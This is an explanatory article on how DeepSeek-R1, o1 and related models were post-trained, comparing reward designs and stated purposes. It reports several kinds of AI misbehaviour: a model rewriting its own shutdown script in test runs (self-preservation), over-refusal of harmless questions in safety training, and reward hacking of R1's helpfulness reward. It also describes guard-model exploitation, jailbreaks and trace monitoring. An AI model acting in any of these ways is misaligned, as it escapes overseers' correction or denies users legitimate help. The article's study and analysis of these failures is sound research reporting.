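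DPO's main limitation is that it learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses as it trains, so training can reinforce good answers that nobody has collected. Later versions of DPO narrow this difference by repeatedly collecting and comparing new responses.

DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF but doesn't use reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning, and that training involved no preferences. You therefore can't tell whether training was for alignment from whether the developer used reinforcement learning.

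Wang and colleagues describe pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and training on verifiable rewards with one update rule, in which a coefficient scales the change in each token's probability. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token. When a developer fine-tunes only on correct answers, it is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. In DPO, it is positive for the preferred response and negative for the rejected one. Judgements about what counts as good enter training through the coefficient and the choice of data.

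### From human comparisons to written principles

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and judging harmful material is unpleasant work, so developers began using language models to make the comparisons based on written criteria. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which people write the principles, a model applies them to pairs of responses, and its choices become the training data.

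By 2026, the three-phase procedure had become one part of training that combined several goals. DeepSeek, for example, used a single stage to train models on reasoning, tool use and general requests. Researchers at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM have combined rewards for safety, answering harmless requests and correct mathematics in one run, as described below. OpenAI has extended the use of written principles by training models to recall its policies and reason about them.

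These changes make "preference" a loose term, because the preference may be a labeller's, a language model's, or a company's, as written in its policy. For R1, it was mostly another DeepSeek model's.

### R1's two reward models

In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the helpfulness model in more detail.

To build the helpfulness data, DeepSeek prompted its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to produce pairs of responses to users' questions. The same model then judged each pair four times, with the labels "Response A" and "Response B" assigned at random each time because a judge may favour whichever response comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, because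 the reward model might otherwise have learned simply to favour longer responses.

This left 66,000 pairs, all on non-reasoning questions from public datasets or from users who had agreed to share their data. DeepSeek describes the reward model as capturing human preferences, but by this account no person judged the pairs. Human preferences influenced them through the choice of questions and whatever had shaped DeepSeek-V3.

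To train the safety reward model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-generated responses, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under the company's guidelines. Training was pointwise, so the reward model learned to classify one response at a time instead of comparing two. Its score therefore has meaning on its own, whereas a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses.

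The helpfulness reward model scores only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model also scores the reasoning trace, so a response can lose reward for harmful content in its trace even when the answer is harmless. Penalizing that content risks making traces less informative. DeepSeek trained both reward models on text of up to 8,192 tokens but set no length limit when using them. R1 often reasons for longer than that, so the safety model may have scored traces longer than anything in its training data.

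DeepSeek put each general prompt in either the helpfulness set or the safety set and gave the response only that set's reward, plus a reward for using the right format. As the paper describes it, the safety reward doesn't distinguish a helpful safe answer from a flat refusal. On a helpfulness prompt, a harmful suggestion would lower the reward only if the helpfulness model happened to score it lower. The paper's supplement lists 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness, so safety prompts made up about 15% of the general prompts.

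### How R1's helpfulness reward went wrong

DeepSeek found that longer training against the helpfulness reward model made R1 worse at some tasks. A graph in the paper's supplement shows the reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and blames biases in the reward model that the language model learned to exploit.

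This explanation is plausible, but the graph shows only that a preference score can rise while capability falls. The helpfulness model had learned only from non-reasoning questions and didn't measure programming ability. Training on general requests could have weakened the habits that made the model good at code, even if people would have liked its new answers to those requests. To distinguish these explanations, DeepSeek would have needed an independent judgement of the same answers, like the one from Anthropic's second reward model.

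DeepSeek's remedy was to use general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps. The first 1,300 steps relied on reasoning problems and rule-based rewards. Only the final 400 steps could make R1 more helpful or harmless, though people often describe the whole stage as the one that aligned it.

The short exposure probably served partly the same purpose as the drift penalty in ordinary RLHF, since R1's own penalty was too weak to keep the model close to its starting point for long.

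### Reasoning about a written policy

The methods so far give the model a score without the reasons behind it. A company might write a long safety policy, have labellers or models apply it, and train on the results, but the model would still have to infer the policy from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering. OpenAI used it for o1 and its other o-series reasoning models.

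The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It gives the model prompts that raise safety questions, together with the relevant part of the policy, and collects responses whose traces discuss the policy. A reward model with access to the policy filters these responses. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the prompts.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the results teaches the model to produce the same reasoning without the policy in front of it.
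4. Reinforcement learning improves how the model uses its trace, with the policy-aware reward model providing the reward.

The method works because the second step deletes the policy from the prompt. The model then can't read the policy, so it can imitate the examples only by learning the policy's content and when each part applies.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to take payments for a website without the police tracing them. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to get around the rules, goes through the relevant policy and decides to refuse. A model that had learned to refuse only requests similar to its training examples might have missed this one, because the encoded text would look like almost none of them.

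No person has to write or label the reasoning or the answers. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, compares the last step to RLHF with an AI instead of human labellers providing the feedback. People still decide what the policy says. In that sense, the method aligns a model with its developer's stated rules, which may not match what users or the public want.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on willingness to answer harmless questions that look risky. It reports that o1 improved on both, and that the training carried over to situations it hadn't covered. Improving on both matters because a model can always become safer by refusing more, and that alone can't explain o1's gains.

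But o1 differed from the other three models in much more than its safety training. It was the only one trained to reason at length before answering, which may account for some of the gain. Measuring what the policy training added would require comparing the same reasoning model with and without it. There are also signs that such training leaves some of the original model's behaviour in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model and uses this attribution to make responses safer as the model answers.

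### Rewarding safe answers that are not refusals

Two papers from 2026 apply the reinforcement learning used for reasoning more directly to safety. Both start from small distilled models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing models on a stronger model's responses. These models reason well for their size but have weak safety training.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, use a reward that is as simple as the one for mathematics:

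| Response | Reward if the request is harmful | Reward if the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Safe answer that isn't a refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe answer | 0 | 0 |

Training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 responses to each prompt. If 4 of the 16 responses to a harmful request are safe, each safe response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each unsafe one gets −0.58. Correct and incorrect answers to a mathematics problem would get the same respective advantages if 4 of the 16 were correct.

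The choice of prompts matters as much as the reward. Zhang and colleagues used 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. A model that refused every request would average 0.5, with the full reward on harmful requests and nothing on harmless ones. A model that complied with every request would do no better. If all the requests were harmful, a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything.

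Zhang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable", but the verifier is another language model, a guard model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe and to recognise refusals. It outputs 0 or 1, as a rule would, but it can make mistakes that matching a known answer cannot, and the language model being trained can learn to exploit them. To guard against this, they used different models to judge the final results. If training had only taught the model to exploit the guard's mistakes, the other models' scores would probably have shown it.

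Rewarding the final answer may still leave a weakness in the reasoning. Once a trace has begun to go along with a harmful request, the model tends to continue. To address this, Self-ReSET uses a guard model to monitor the trace token by token. When the guard marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the program cuts the trace at the first of them and stores what came before. The model is later trained to recover from its own mistakes by continuing from this stored beginning, and it is rewarded only if it reaches a safe answer. In a check on 2,935 partial traces, with GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, the guard wrongly flagged 104 and missed 904 unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues preferred missing some unsafe traces to storing safe ones by mistake.

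Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained on three kinds of prompt together, each with its own reward:

- For 1,000 harmful requests, the reward was a guard model's graded estimate of how safe the answer was.
- For 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, another language model gave 0 for a refusal, 0.5 if it was unclear whether the model had complied, and 1 for a proper answer.
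- For 3,000 mathematics problems, the reward was for a correct answer.

The RECAP method starts half of the safety-related responses with bad reasoning from another model. This reasoning is too compliant for harmful requests and too cautious for harmless ones, and the model being trained must override it to get the reward.

Both papers also tested plain reinforcement learning, with the same rewards but without these additions. The table gives results for one model from each paper. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely. The requests are undisguised in StrongREJECT and disguised in WildJailbreak. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer program. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

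| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, before | 40.1 | 48.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Plain reinforcement | 95.6 | 70.5 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 97.5 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Peng and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, before | 57.8 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Plain reinforcement | 96.8 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
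| RECAP | 99.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 |

The figures are comparable within each paper but not between them. Before training, the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.8 on WildJailbreak in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 24.4 in Peng and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different judges and different samples of prompts.

Most of the gain on undisguised requests came from plain reinforcement. Rewarding safe answers, as judged by a fairly small guard model, was enough to take the first model from 40% to 96%. Disguised requests were harder, and practice in recovering from bad reasoning made a large difference on them. Mathematics scores hardly changed in the first paper and rose slightly in the second, which included mathematics in the training. In these models, rewarding safety did not cause the loss of reasoning accuracy known as the safety tax.

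In the second paper, however, plain reinforcement learning reduced the share of harmless questions the 8-billion-parameter model answered, from 90% to 78%, even though the training rewarded answering them. The paper's 14-billion-parameter model showed no such drop.

In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced the guard's graded score with a simple label of safe or unsafe and trained the 8-billion-parameter model again. With plain reinforcement, it now answered 89% of the harmless questions, and its scores on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak were practically unchanged. The graded version may have refused more because a graded score can keep rising as an answer becomes more cautious, whereas a label gives no further reward once the answer is safe. Peng and colleagues conclude instead that graded scores give more safety. This is true of RECAP, whose WildJailbreak score was 89% with graded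 rewards and 82% with labels, but RECAP also answered fewer harmless questions with graded rewards.

Language models supplied both the rewards and most of the test results, but Peng and colleagues also had three people judge 250 of the responses. They rated 82% of the plain model's responses and 93% of RECAP's as safe, both within a percentage point of GPT-4o's ratings.

### The rewards compared

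R1's training used both reinforcement learning for reasoning and preference training, and its safety reward model resembles the guard models in the 2026 papers. The table shows how the three kinds of reward differ.

| | Reasoning reinforcement | Preference training | Safety-rewarded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A rule that matches a known answer or runs software tests | A reward model trained on comparisons by people or another model | A guard or reward model trained on safety labels or given a written policy |
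| Text scored | The final answer, plus a check that the trace is in its tags | Usually the whole response; only the final answer for R1's helpfulness reward | The final answer in Self-ReSET and RECAP; the trace as well for R1's safety reward |
| Typical failure | Correct answers reached by guessing or flawed reasoning; programs that pass weak tests | Answers that score well without being better, sometimes with a loss of ability | Refusals of harmless requests; harmful answers that the judge misses |
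| Behaviour rewarded | Getting the answer right | Writing what the judge prefers | Answering safely and, if the reward includes it, not refusing harmless requests |

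## What the developers say each training step is for

A reward formula shows what a training step rewards, but not why the developer included the step. For that, outsiders depend on the developer's account, usually a technical report with its reasons spread across stage titles, summaries, data descriptions and appendices. *DeepSeek-R1* is a useful report to practise on because it is unusually detailed and gives different reasons for the same step in different places.

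### The stated purposes of R1's stages

The titles below come from the January 2025 version of the paper. "Rejection sampling" means generating many responses and keeping only the good ones.

| Stage | DeepSeek's title | Purpose DeepSeek gives |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on readable traces (Dev1) | Cold Start | A stable start for reinforcement learning; a better experience for users |
| Reasoning reinforcement (Dev2) | Reasoning-oriented Reinforcement Learning | Better reasoning, in a readable style and a single language |
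| Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples (Dev3) | Rejection Sampling and Supervised Fine-Tuning | A foundation for both reasoning and other abilities, such as writing |
| Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards (R1) | Reinforcement Learning for all Scenarios | Helpfulness and harmlessness, "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities" |

Only one of these titles names a purpose. "Reinforcement Learning for all Scenarios" describes the range of prompts, although people usually call this stage alignment. The paper's detailed description of this last stage names reasoning as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, although a reader of the paper's list of contributions would naturally assign one aim to each reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek describes the two stages there as "aimed at discovering improved reasoning patterns and aligning with human preferences".

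The helpfulness reward, which DeepSeek describes as capturing human preferences, also favoured accuracy, at least on questions where the judge knew the answer. DeepSeek's published instructions for the model that judged pairs of responses define a helpful answer as one that responds correctly to the prompt or follows its instructions. DeepSeek told the judge to write its own answer first and then correct any mistakes in the two responses. Relevance, concision and, where needed, creativity also count. The instructions don't mention harm, which DeepSeek left to the safety reward model.

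DeepSeek is most candid about the readable reasoning traces used at the start of training. It calls the motivation "primarily product-driven", since users find a response more engaging when the reasoning reads like one person's thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek concedes that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also says that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence. This step is hard to classify as either capability or alignment, because it gives users something they like but may make it harder for them to judge how far to rely on the model.

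DeepSeek also considered readers in the next two stages. For the 800,000 samples, it discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. When it generated traces for non-reasoning examples, it asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and an opening about who the user is and what they need, including unstated needs. During reinforcement learning for reasoning, it added the reward for language consistency, which it calls alignment.

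DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, not on R1 itself. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency held steady, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. That drop makes the stated purpose more believable, because a company has little reason to keep a step that lowers its scores unless it wants something else from it. The test doesn't show how much coding ability R1 itself lost, if any.

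### Two versions of the paper

Much of this detail was missing when R1 came out. The January 2025 version had no section on safety, and its only appendix listed contributors and acknowledgements. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. Its supplement has sections on the reinforcement learning prompts, the readable traces, reward hacking, the language test and safety. DeepSeek added similar material to its own version of the paper in January 2026. For the first eight months, readers had to judge the purpose of R1's training without the prompt counts or the remark about the product.

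Peer review explains some of the change. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek responded to reviewers' comments by toning down language that made the model sound human and clarifying what data it had used and how safe the model was. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told the magazine that without a norm of publishing such details, it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks.

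DeepSeek's stated reason for using readable traces changed in emphasis between versions. In January 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the traces prevented an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. It also asked whether a small amount of good data could improve reasoning or speed up training, and how to make a "user-friendly" model. The later version mainly emphasizes the product. These reasons are compatible, since the same examples can stabilize training and please users. But readers would probably have classified the step as capability work if they had seen only the earlier version, and as product design if they had seen only the later one.

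DeepSeek also became more careful in describing what reinforcement learning had achieved. In the earlier version, it called R1-Zero's "aha moment" a reminder that the method could "unlock new levels of intelligence in artificial systems". In the later version's conclusion, it wrote that self-verification and reflection "appeared to emerge organically". Some results also differ, such as R1-Zero's final accuracy on the AIME mathematics test, which is 71.0% in the first version and 77.9% in the revision, so anyone quoting the paper should specify the version.

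### Prompts and steps

Another way to check a stated purpose is to look at what the developer spent on it. DeepSeek lists these prompts for reinforcement learning:

| Type of prompt | Number |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 |
| Science (multiple choice) | 22,000 |
| Code | 17,000 |
| Logic | 15,000 |
| General (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 66,000 |

That makes 80,000 reasoning prompts and 66,000 general ones, which looks like a fairly even split between two purposes. The accompanying text is less clear than the table. It describes 66,000 questions on helpfulness and "additionally" 12,000 on harmlessness, whereas the table appears to count both types within the 66,000. Similarly, the text lists 17,000 competition coding questions "along with" 8,000 bug-fixing problems, whereas the table gives 17,000 for both together. The total could therefore be from 146,000 to 166,000, with safety prompts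 making up 7% or 8% in every case.

The number of prompts is also a poor guide to how much training each kind received, because DeepSeek used the general prompts only in the last 400 steps. If each of those steps used 32 questions, as in R1-Zero's training, they covered 12,800 in total, including some reasoning problems, so R1 trained on at most about a fifth of the 66,000 general prompts. If DeepSeek also drew questions in proportion to the number of prompts of each kind, roughly 1,000 of the 12,800 were about safety.

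The running time shows a similar pattern. DeepSeek reports that R1's training cost $82,000 and took about 80 hours on 512 GPUs, compared with 198 hours for R1-Zero. Those 80 hours included the earlier reasoning stage, so if all steps took about equally long, the 400 steps with preference rewards took less than 19 hours.

The supervised fine-tuning data leans even further towards reasoning. General examples make up 22% of the 800,000 samples but only about 6% of the tokens, because they average about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 6,100 for mathematics and about 7,400 for code. DeepSeek describes the general examples as writing, open-ended questions, role play and similar tasks, and gives no separate figure for safety.

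Technical limits helped shape these figures, so they aren't simply a ranking of DeepSeek's priorities. DeepSeek kept preference training short to limit reward hacking, and where it lacked a reliable reward it used supervised examples with human annotation. A developer that cared a great deal about helpfulness might have done the same. Similarly, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, which doesn't imply that it had little interest in a model that could write software.

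Even so, to call R1's reinforcement learning as a whole "alignment" gives the wrong impression of where the work went.

### How far to trust a stated purpose

A developer's published purpose for a training step is good evidence of what it wants others to believe about the step and reasonable evidence of what it intended, but it can't establish that the step worked. The stated purpose is more convincing when the developer also reports a drawback, as with the language reward, or when the data and rewards fit the stated aim.

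Developers also describe the same training differently to different readers. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, an undated explanation for users of its services, DeepSeek divides training into pre-training and "optimization training". The company says it builds specialised safety data in the second phase "to align the model with human values". The document never mentions reinforcement learning or any training meant to improve reasoning. It also lists "optimizing alignment strategies" among the ways to reduce false statements, so "alignment" here covers accuracy as well as values. A user who read only this explanation would think the later training was mainly for safety, whereas the title of the *Nature* article suggests it was mainly for reasoning. Neither text is false, but the explanation is meant to reassure users, while the article reports a scientific result.

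We can know why a company rewarded an answer without knowing what the model learned from the reward. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, reviewed the *Nature* paper. He told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that the company had "basically showed its hand", which lets others check and improve its algorithms. But he also thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside any of DeepSeek's models.

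### OpenAI and Alibaba

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it presented the model as an advance in both reasoning and safety. It said that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its reasoning trace productively, and argued that a model able to reason about OpenAI's policies could apply them more reliably. DeepSeek made no such argument for R1. It gave reasoning and safety separate rewards and treated readable reasoning mainly as a benefit to users.

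OpenAI's claim is about what reasoning makes possible, not what reinforcement learning for reasoning does by itself. Deliberative alignment starts from a reasoning model trained without safety data, so by OpenAI's account the safety gains came from later safety training that used the model's ability to reason. The gains are not evidence that rewarding correct mathematics makes a model safer.

The two companies also had different goals for the trace. DeepSeek made R1's traces easier to read and had its safety reward model score them. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from users, partly for competitive reasons. It said it wanted to be able to monitor them for signs of manipulation, and argued that this would work only if it did not train the trace to comply with policies or please users. The deliberative alignment paper, published three months later, described fine-tuning on traces that discuss the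 policy, which is in some tension with that principle. The final reinforcement learning step is more consistent with it, because the reward model did not see the trace.

Alibaba trained Qwen3 in four stages much like R1's, but described the last one differently. It said this "general" reinforcement learning was meant to broadly improve the model's capabilities and stability, whereas DeepSeek's description of R1's last stage stresses human preferences. Qwen3's last stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format, using tools and giving answers that people prefer. Both models' last stages mix rule-based and model-based rewards, so readers can infer little about the rewards from how each company described the stage.

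Alibaba acknowledged that scores on some of the hardest mathematics and coding tests fell after the last two stages, and it accepted this in exchange for a more versatile model. Like DeepSeek's remark about the language reward, this is more informative than a general statement that a stage serves several purposes, because it shows which of its conflicting aims the developer was willing to compromise slightly.

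### DeepSeek's later models

R1's training has separate stages, so a reader can ask what each one was for, but DeepSeek-V3.2 merges the stages into one. DeepSeek merged them because a model trained on one thing after another tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, and training on everything together helps to avoid this. The merged stage still uses distinct rewards, and it keeps the language-consistency reward alongside the rule-based rewards for reasoning and tool use.

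V3.2 has no separate alignment stage, although its training includes rewards for alignment. Its developers can state a purpose for each reward, but there is no checkpoint between the reasoning rewards and the preference rewards, so outsiders can't compare the model before and after either one. Each reward's influence depends on how many prompts of its kind are used and how strongly the reward is weighted.

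V4 trains separate experts for different subjects, whereas R1's training was divided mainly by stage. V4 also needs an extra step to merge the experts, which could change the finished model in ways that no single expert's reward was meant to.

### The risk policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of how it intends to manage severe risks from its models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It concerns the release of models, not their training, but it draws the same distinction between capability and alignment. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, DeepSeek holds that risk depends on a model's abilities, its behavioural tendencies,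 the resources it can use and where people deploy it. Two models equally able to deceive can therefore pose different risks if one is less inclined to do so.

The rules for release nevertheless start from ability. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones, separately in each of the four risk areas, and puts it in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
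|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, plus documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's limits for unacceptable risk |

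A highly capable model with no inclination to cause harm would still be placed in the top tier. This makes sense for open weights, because a good disposition at release offers limited reassurance. DeepSeek acknowledged in its R1 paper that others could fine-tune a public model and weaken its built-in protections, and it is far easier to change a downloaded model's inclinations than to give it new abilities.

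DeepSeek also requires tests of open-weight candidates without the safeguards that surround its online service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). These tests matter because DeepSeek relied on an external filter for part of R1's safety, and that filter doesn't come with the weights. On DeepSeek's own service, a list of keywords flagged risky conversations. DeepSeek-V3 then reviewed them against eleven written standards, which covered topics from discrimination and dangerous goods to compliance with local policies and laws, and could have a response withdrawn. DeepSeek recommended that other companies running R1 build a similar system.

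About a week before the policy came out, the research organisation Concordia AI published test results for a DeepSeek model. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The first figure better indicates how training had shaped the model's tendencies, because the safeguards are outside the model.

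The policy is a statement of intent, like the purposes given in a technical report. The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, safety, legal and product, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Liu Xiaojie adds that it remains to be seen whether companies keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek also says that the published description of each future model will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model, a commitment that will be easy to check. The January 2025 R1 paper had no such statement.

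## What changed between DeepSeek-R1's training stages

DeepSeek ran the same benchmarks on R1-Zero, the three intermediate checkpoints and the finished R1, so readers can partly check its account of what each stage was for. The difference in scores between one checkpoint and the next is an estimate of what the training between them changed. This estimate is sound only if the later model continues from the earlier one and the training between them changed a single thing. R1's stages often don't meet both conditions.

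*DeepSeek-R1* covers about twenty benchmarks, and four of them are enough to show the method:

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% won) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (% won) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

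AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and DeepSeek averaged the scores from 64 attempts at each. The Codeforces rating uses problems from ten contests to estimate how the model would rank among human programmers. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with a fixed set of answers from an OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. GPT-4 Turbo receives only the final answers, not the reasoning traces.

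### The two reinforcement learning stages

| | Reasoning reinforcement (Dev1 to Dev2) | Mixed rewards (Dev3 to R1) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +15.0 | +1.7 |
| Codeforces | +153 | +283 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +5.7 | +25.5 |
| ArenaHard | −3.8 | +16.7 |

DeepSeek's interpretation is that the first stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning, improved reasoning and the last stage mainly improved what users like. Three of the four rows fit this. The first stage added the equivalent of four and a half AIME questions out of 30, while the last added half a question. The two win rates changed little on balance in the first stage and rose steeply in the last.

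Alibaba's Qwen3 gives some support to the first half of this reading. According to Wang and colleagues, its AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps of reinforcement learning for reasoning. That is also a 15-point gain, though the starting model and data were different.

The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the last stage, almost twice the 153-point rise in the reasoning stage. DeepSeek describes the last stage's improvements in code and mathematics as marginal, because most of the reasoning gains had come in earlier stages, but a 283-point gain would be large for a human competitor. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, in which a player with a 153-point lead has an expected score of about 71% against the lower-rated player, and a player with a 283-point lead about 84%.

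"Marginal" is a fair description of another programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, for which DeepSeek gives results by difficulty:

| LiveCodeBench (% correct) | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

Here reinforcement learning on reasoning added about eight points on medium problems and seven on hard ones, while the last stage added two on medium and one on hard. Every checkpoint solves nearly all the easy problems, so they are almost useless for comparing stages. The last stage appears to have hardly affected programming if judged only by LiveCodeBench, but to have affected it substantially if judged only by Codeforces, so it is better to check more than one benchmark before deciding whether a stage changed an ability.

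The last stage's label also leaves out further reasoning reinforcement, a likely cause of the Codeforces gain. This made up most of the stage, since DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The preference rewards are an unlikely source of the gain, because Codeforces performance fell when DeepSeek trained for longer against the helpfulness reward model. The win rates probably rose mostly in the final 400 steps, since reasoning reinforcement had done little to raise them between Dev1 and Dev2, but this is an inference from a different part of the training. Scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, would have largely shown where the gains came from, but DeepSeek published none.

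### What the win rates measure

The 16.7-point gain in ArenaHard win rate is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, because the last training stage rewarded R1 for meeting much the same written standard that ArenaHard uses. To build the training data for the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek gave its judge, DeepSeek-V3, the instructions that ArenaHard gives to GPT-4 Turbo. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek trained on the benchmark's questions, but some of the gain may reflect a good fit to that standard, which people with other tastes might not share.

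ArenaHard also measures a mix of preference and ability. Its prompts include coding and debugging, and a judge that follows the instructions will mark down wrong code even if it is pleasantly presented. DeepSeek treats the last stage's gain as evidence about user preferences, but elsewhere in the paper it says that R1's better reasoning "translates" into higher ArenaHard scores than DeepSeek-V3's.

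The checkpoints give little support to that second claim. DeepSeek-V3 scores 39.2 on AIME and 85.5 on ArenaHard. Dev3 scored about twice as high as V3 on AIME but ten points lower on ArenaHard. Between Dev1 and Dev2, the ArenaHard score fell while reasoning improved. R1 overtook V3 on ArenaHard only after the last stage, so better reasoning was evidently not enough by itself to produce a higher score there. It may have helped once the preference rewards were added.

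In independent voting on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous models' answers, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in late January 2025, after an adjustment for style. The ranking covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show which training stage led users to prefer its answers.

### No safety scores for the checkpoints

The benchmarks in DeepSeek's stage comparison cover knowledge, reasoning, programming, instruction following and answer preference, but not safety. DeepSeek reports safety results for only one of the stages, the finished R1. In the company's own tests, R1 without the external filter gave unsafe answers more often than V3.

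The comparison therefore can't show which stage made R1 safer, or whether one of them made it less safe. The last stage is the most likely source of any improvement because it had a safety reward, but the fine-tuning before it reused part of V3's training data, which could have already taught Dev3 to refuse some requests. Outside researchers can't test the stages separately because DeepSeek released R1-Zero, R1 and six distilled models but not Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3.

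In the January 2025 version of the paper, R1 scored 63.7 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while V3 scored 68.0. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to R1's tendency to refuse some of the questions after safety training, and wrote that R1 could score above 70 without this training. If so, the safety reward changed R1's behaviour enough to lower its score by at least six points. This is evidence that R1 refused more questions, which doesn't necessarily mean it became safer. The figure also suggests that DeepSeek had tested, or at least estimated, a version of R1 without safety training, but it did not publish that version's other scores.

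### Where Dev3 came from

R1's weights carry the direct effects of only some of its training stages, because Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are not successive versions of one model. Their names can suggest otherwise, as can the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which calls them "intermediate checkpoints of DeepSeek-R1".

Secondary accounts don't settle which model the second fine-tuning began with. *What Broke & Why* describes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning again and reinforcement learning again, with each stage producing material for the next, but doesn't identify that model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reduces the process to two stages, fine-tuning on a few thousand traces and then GRPO. Someone who relied on the two-stage version would credit reinforcement learning for reasoning with R1's 87.6 on AlpacaEval, although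 the checkpoint from that stage scored 55.8.

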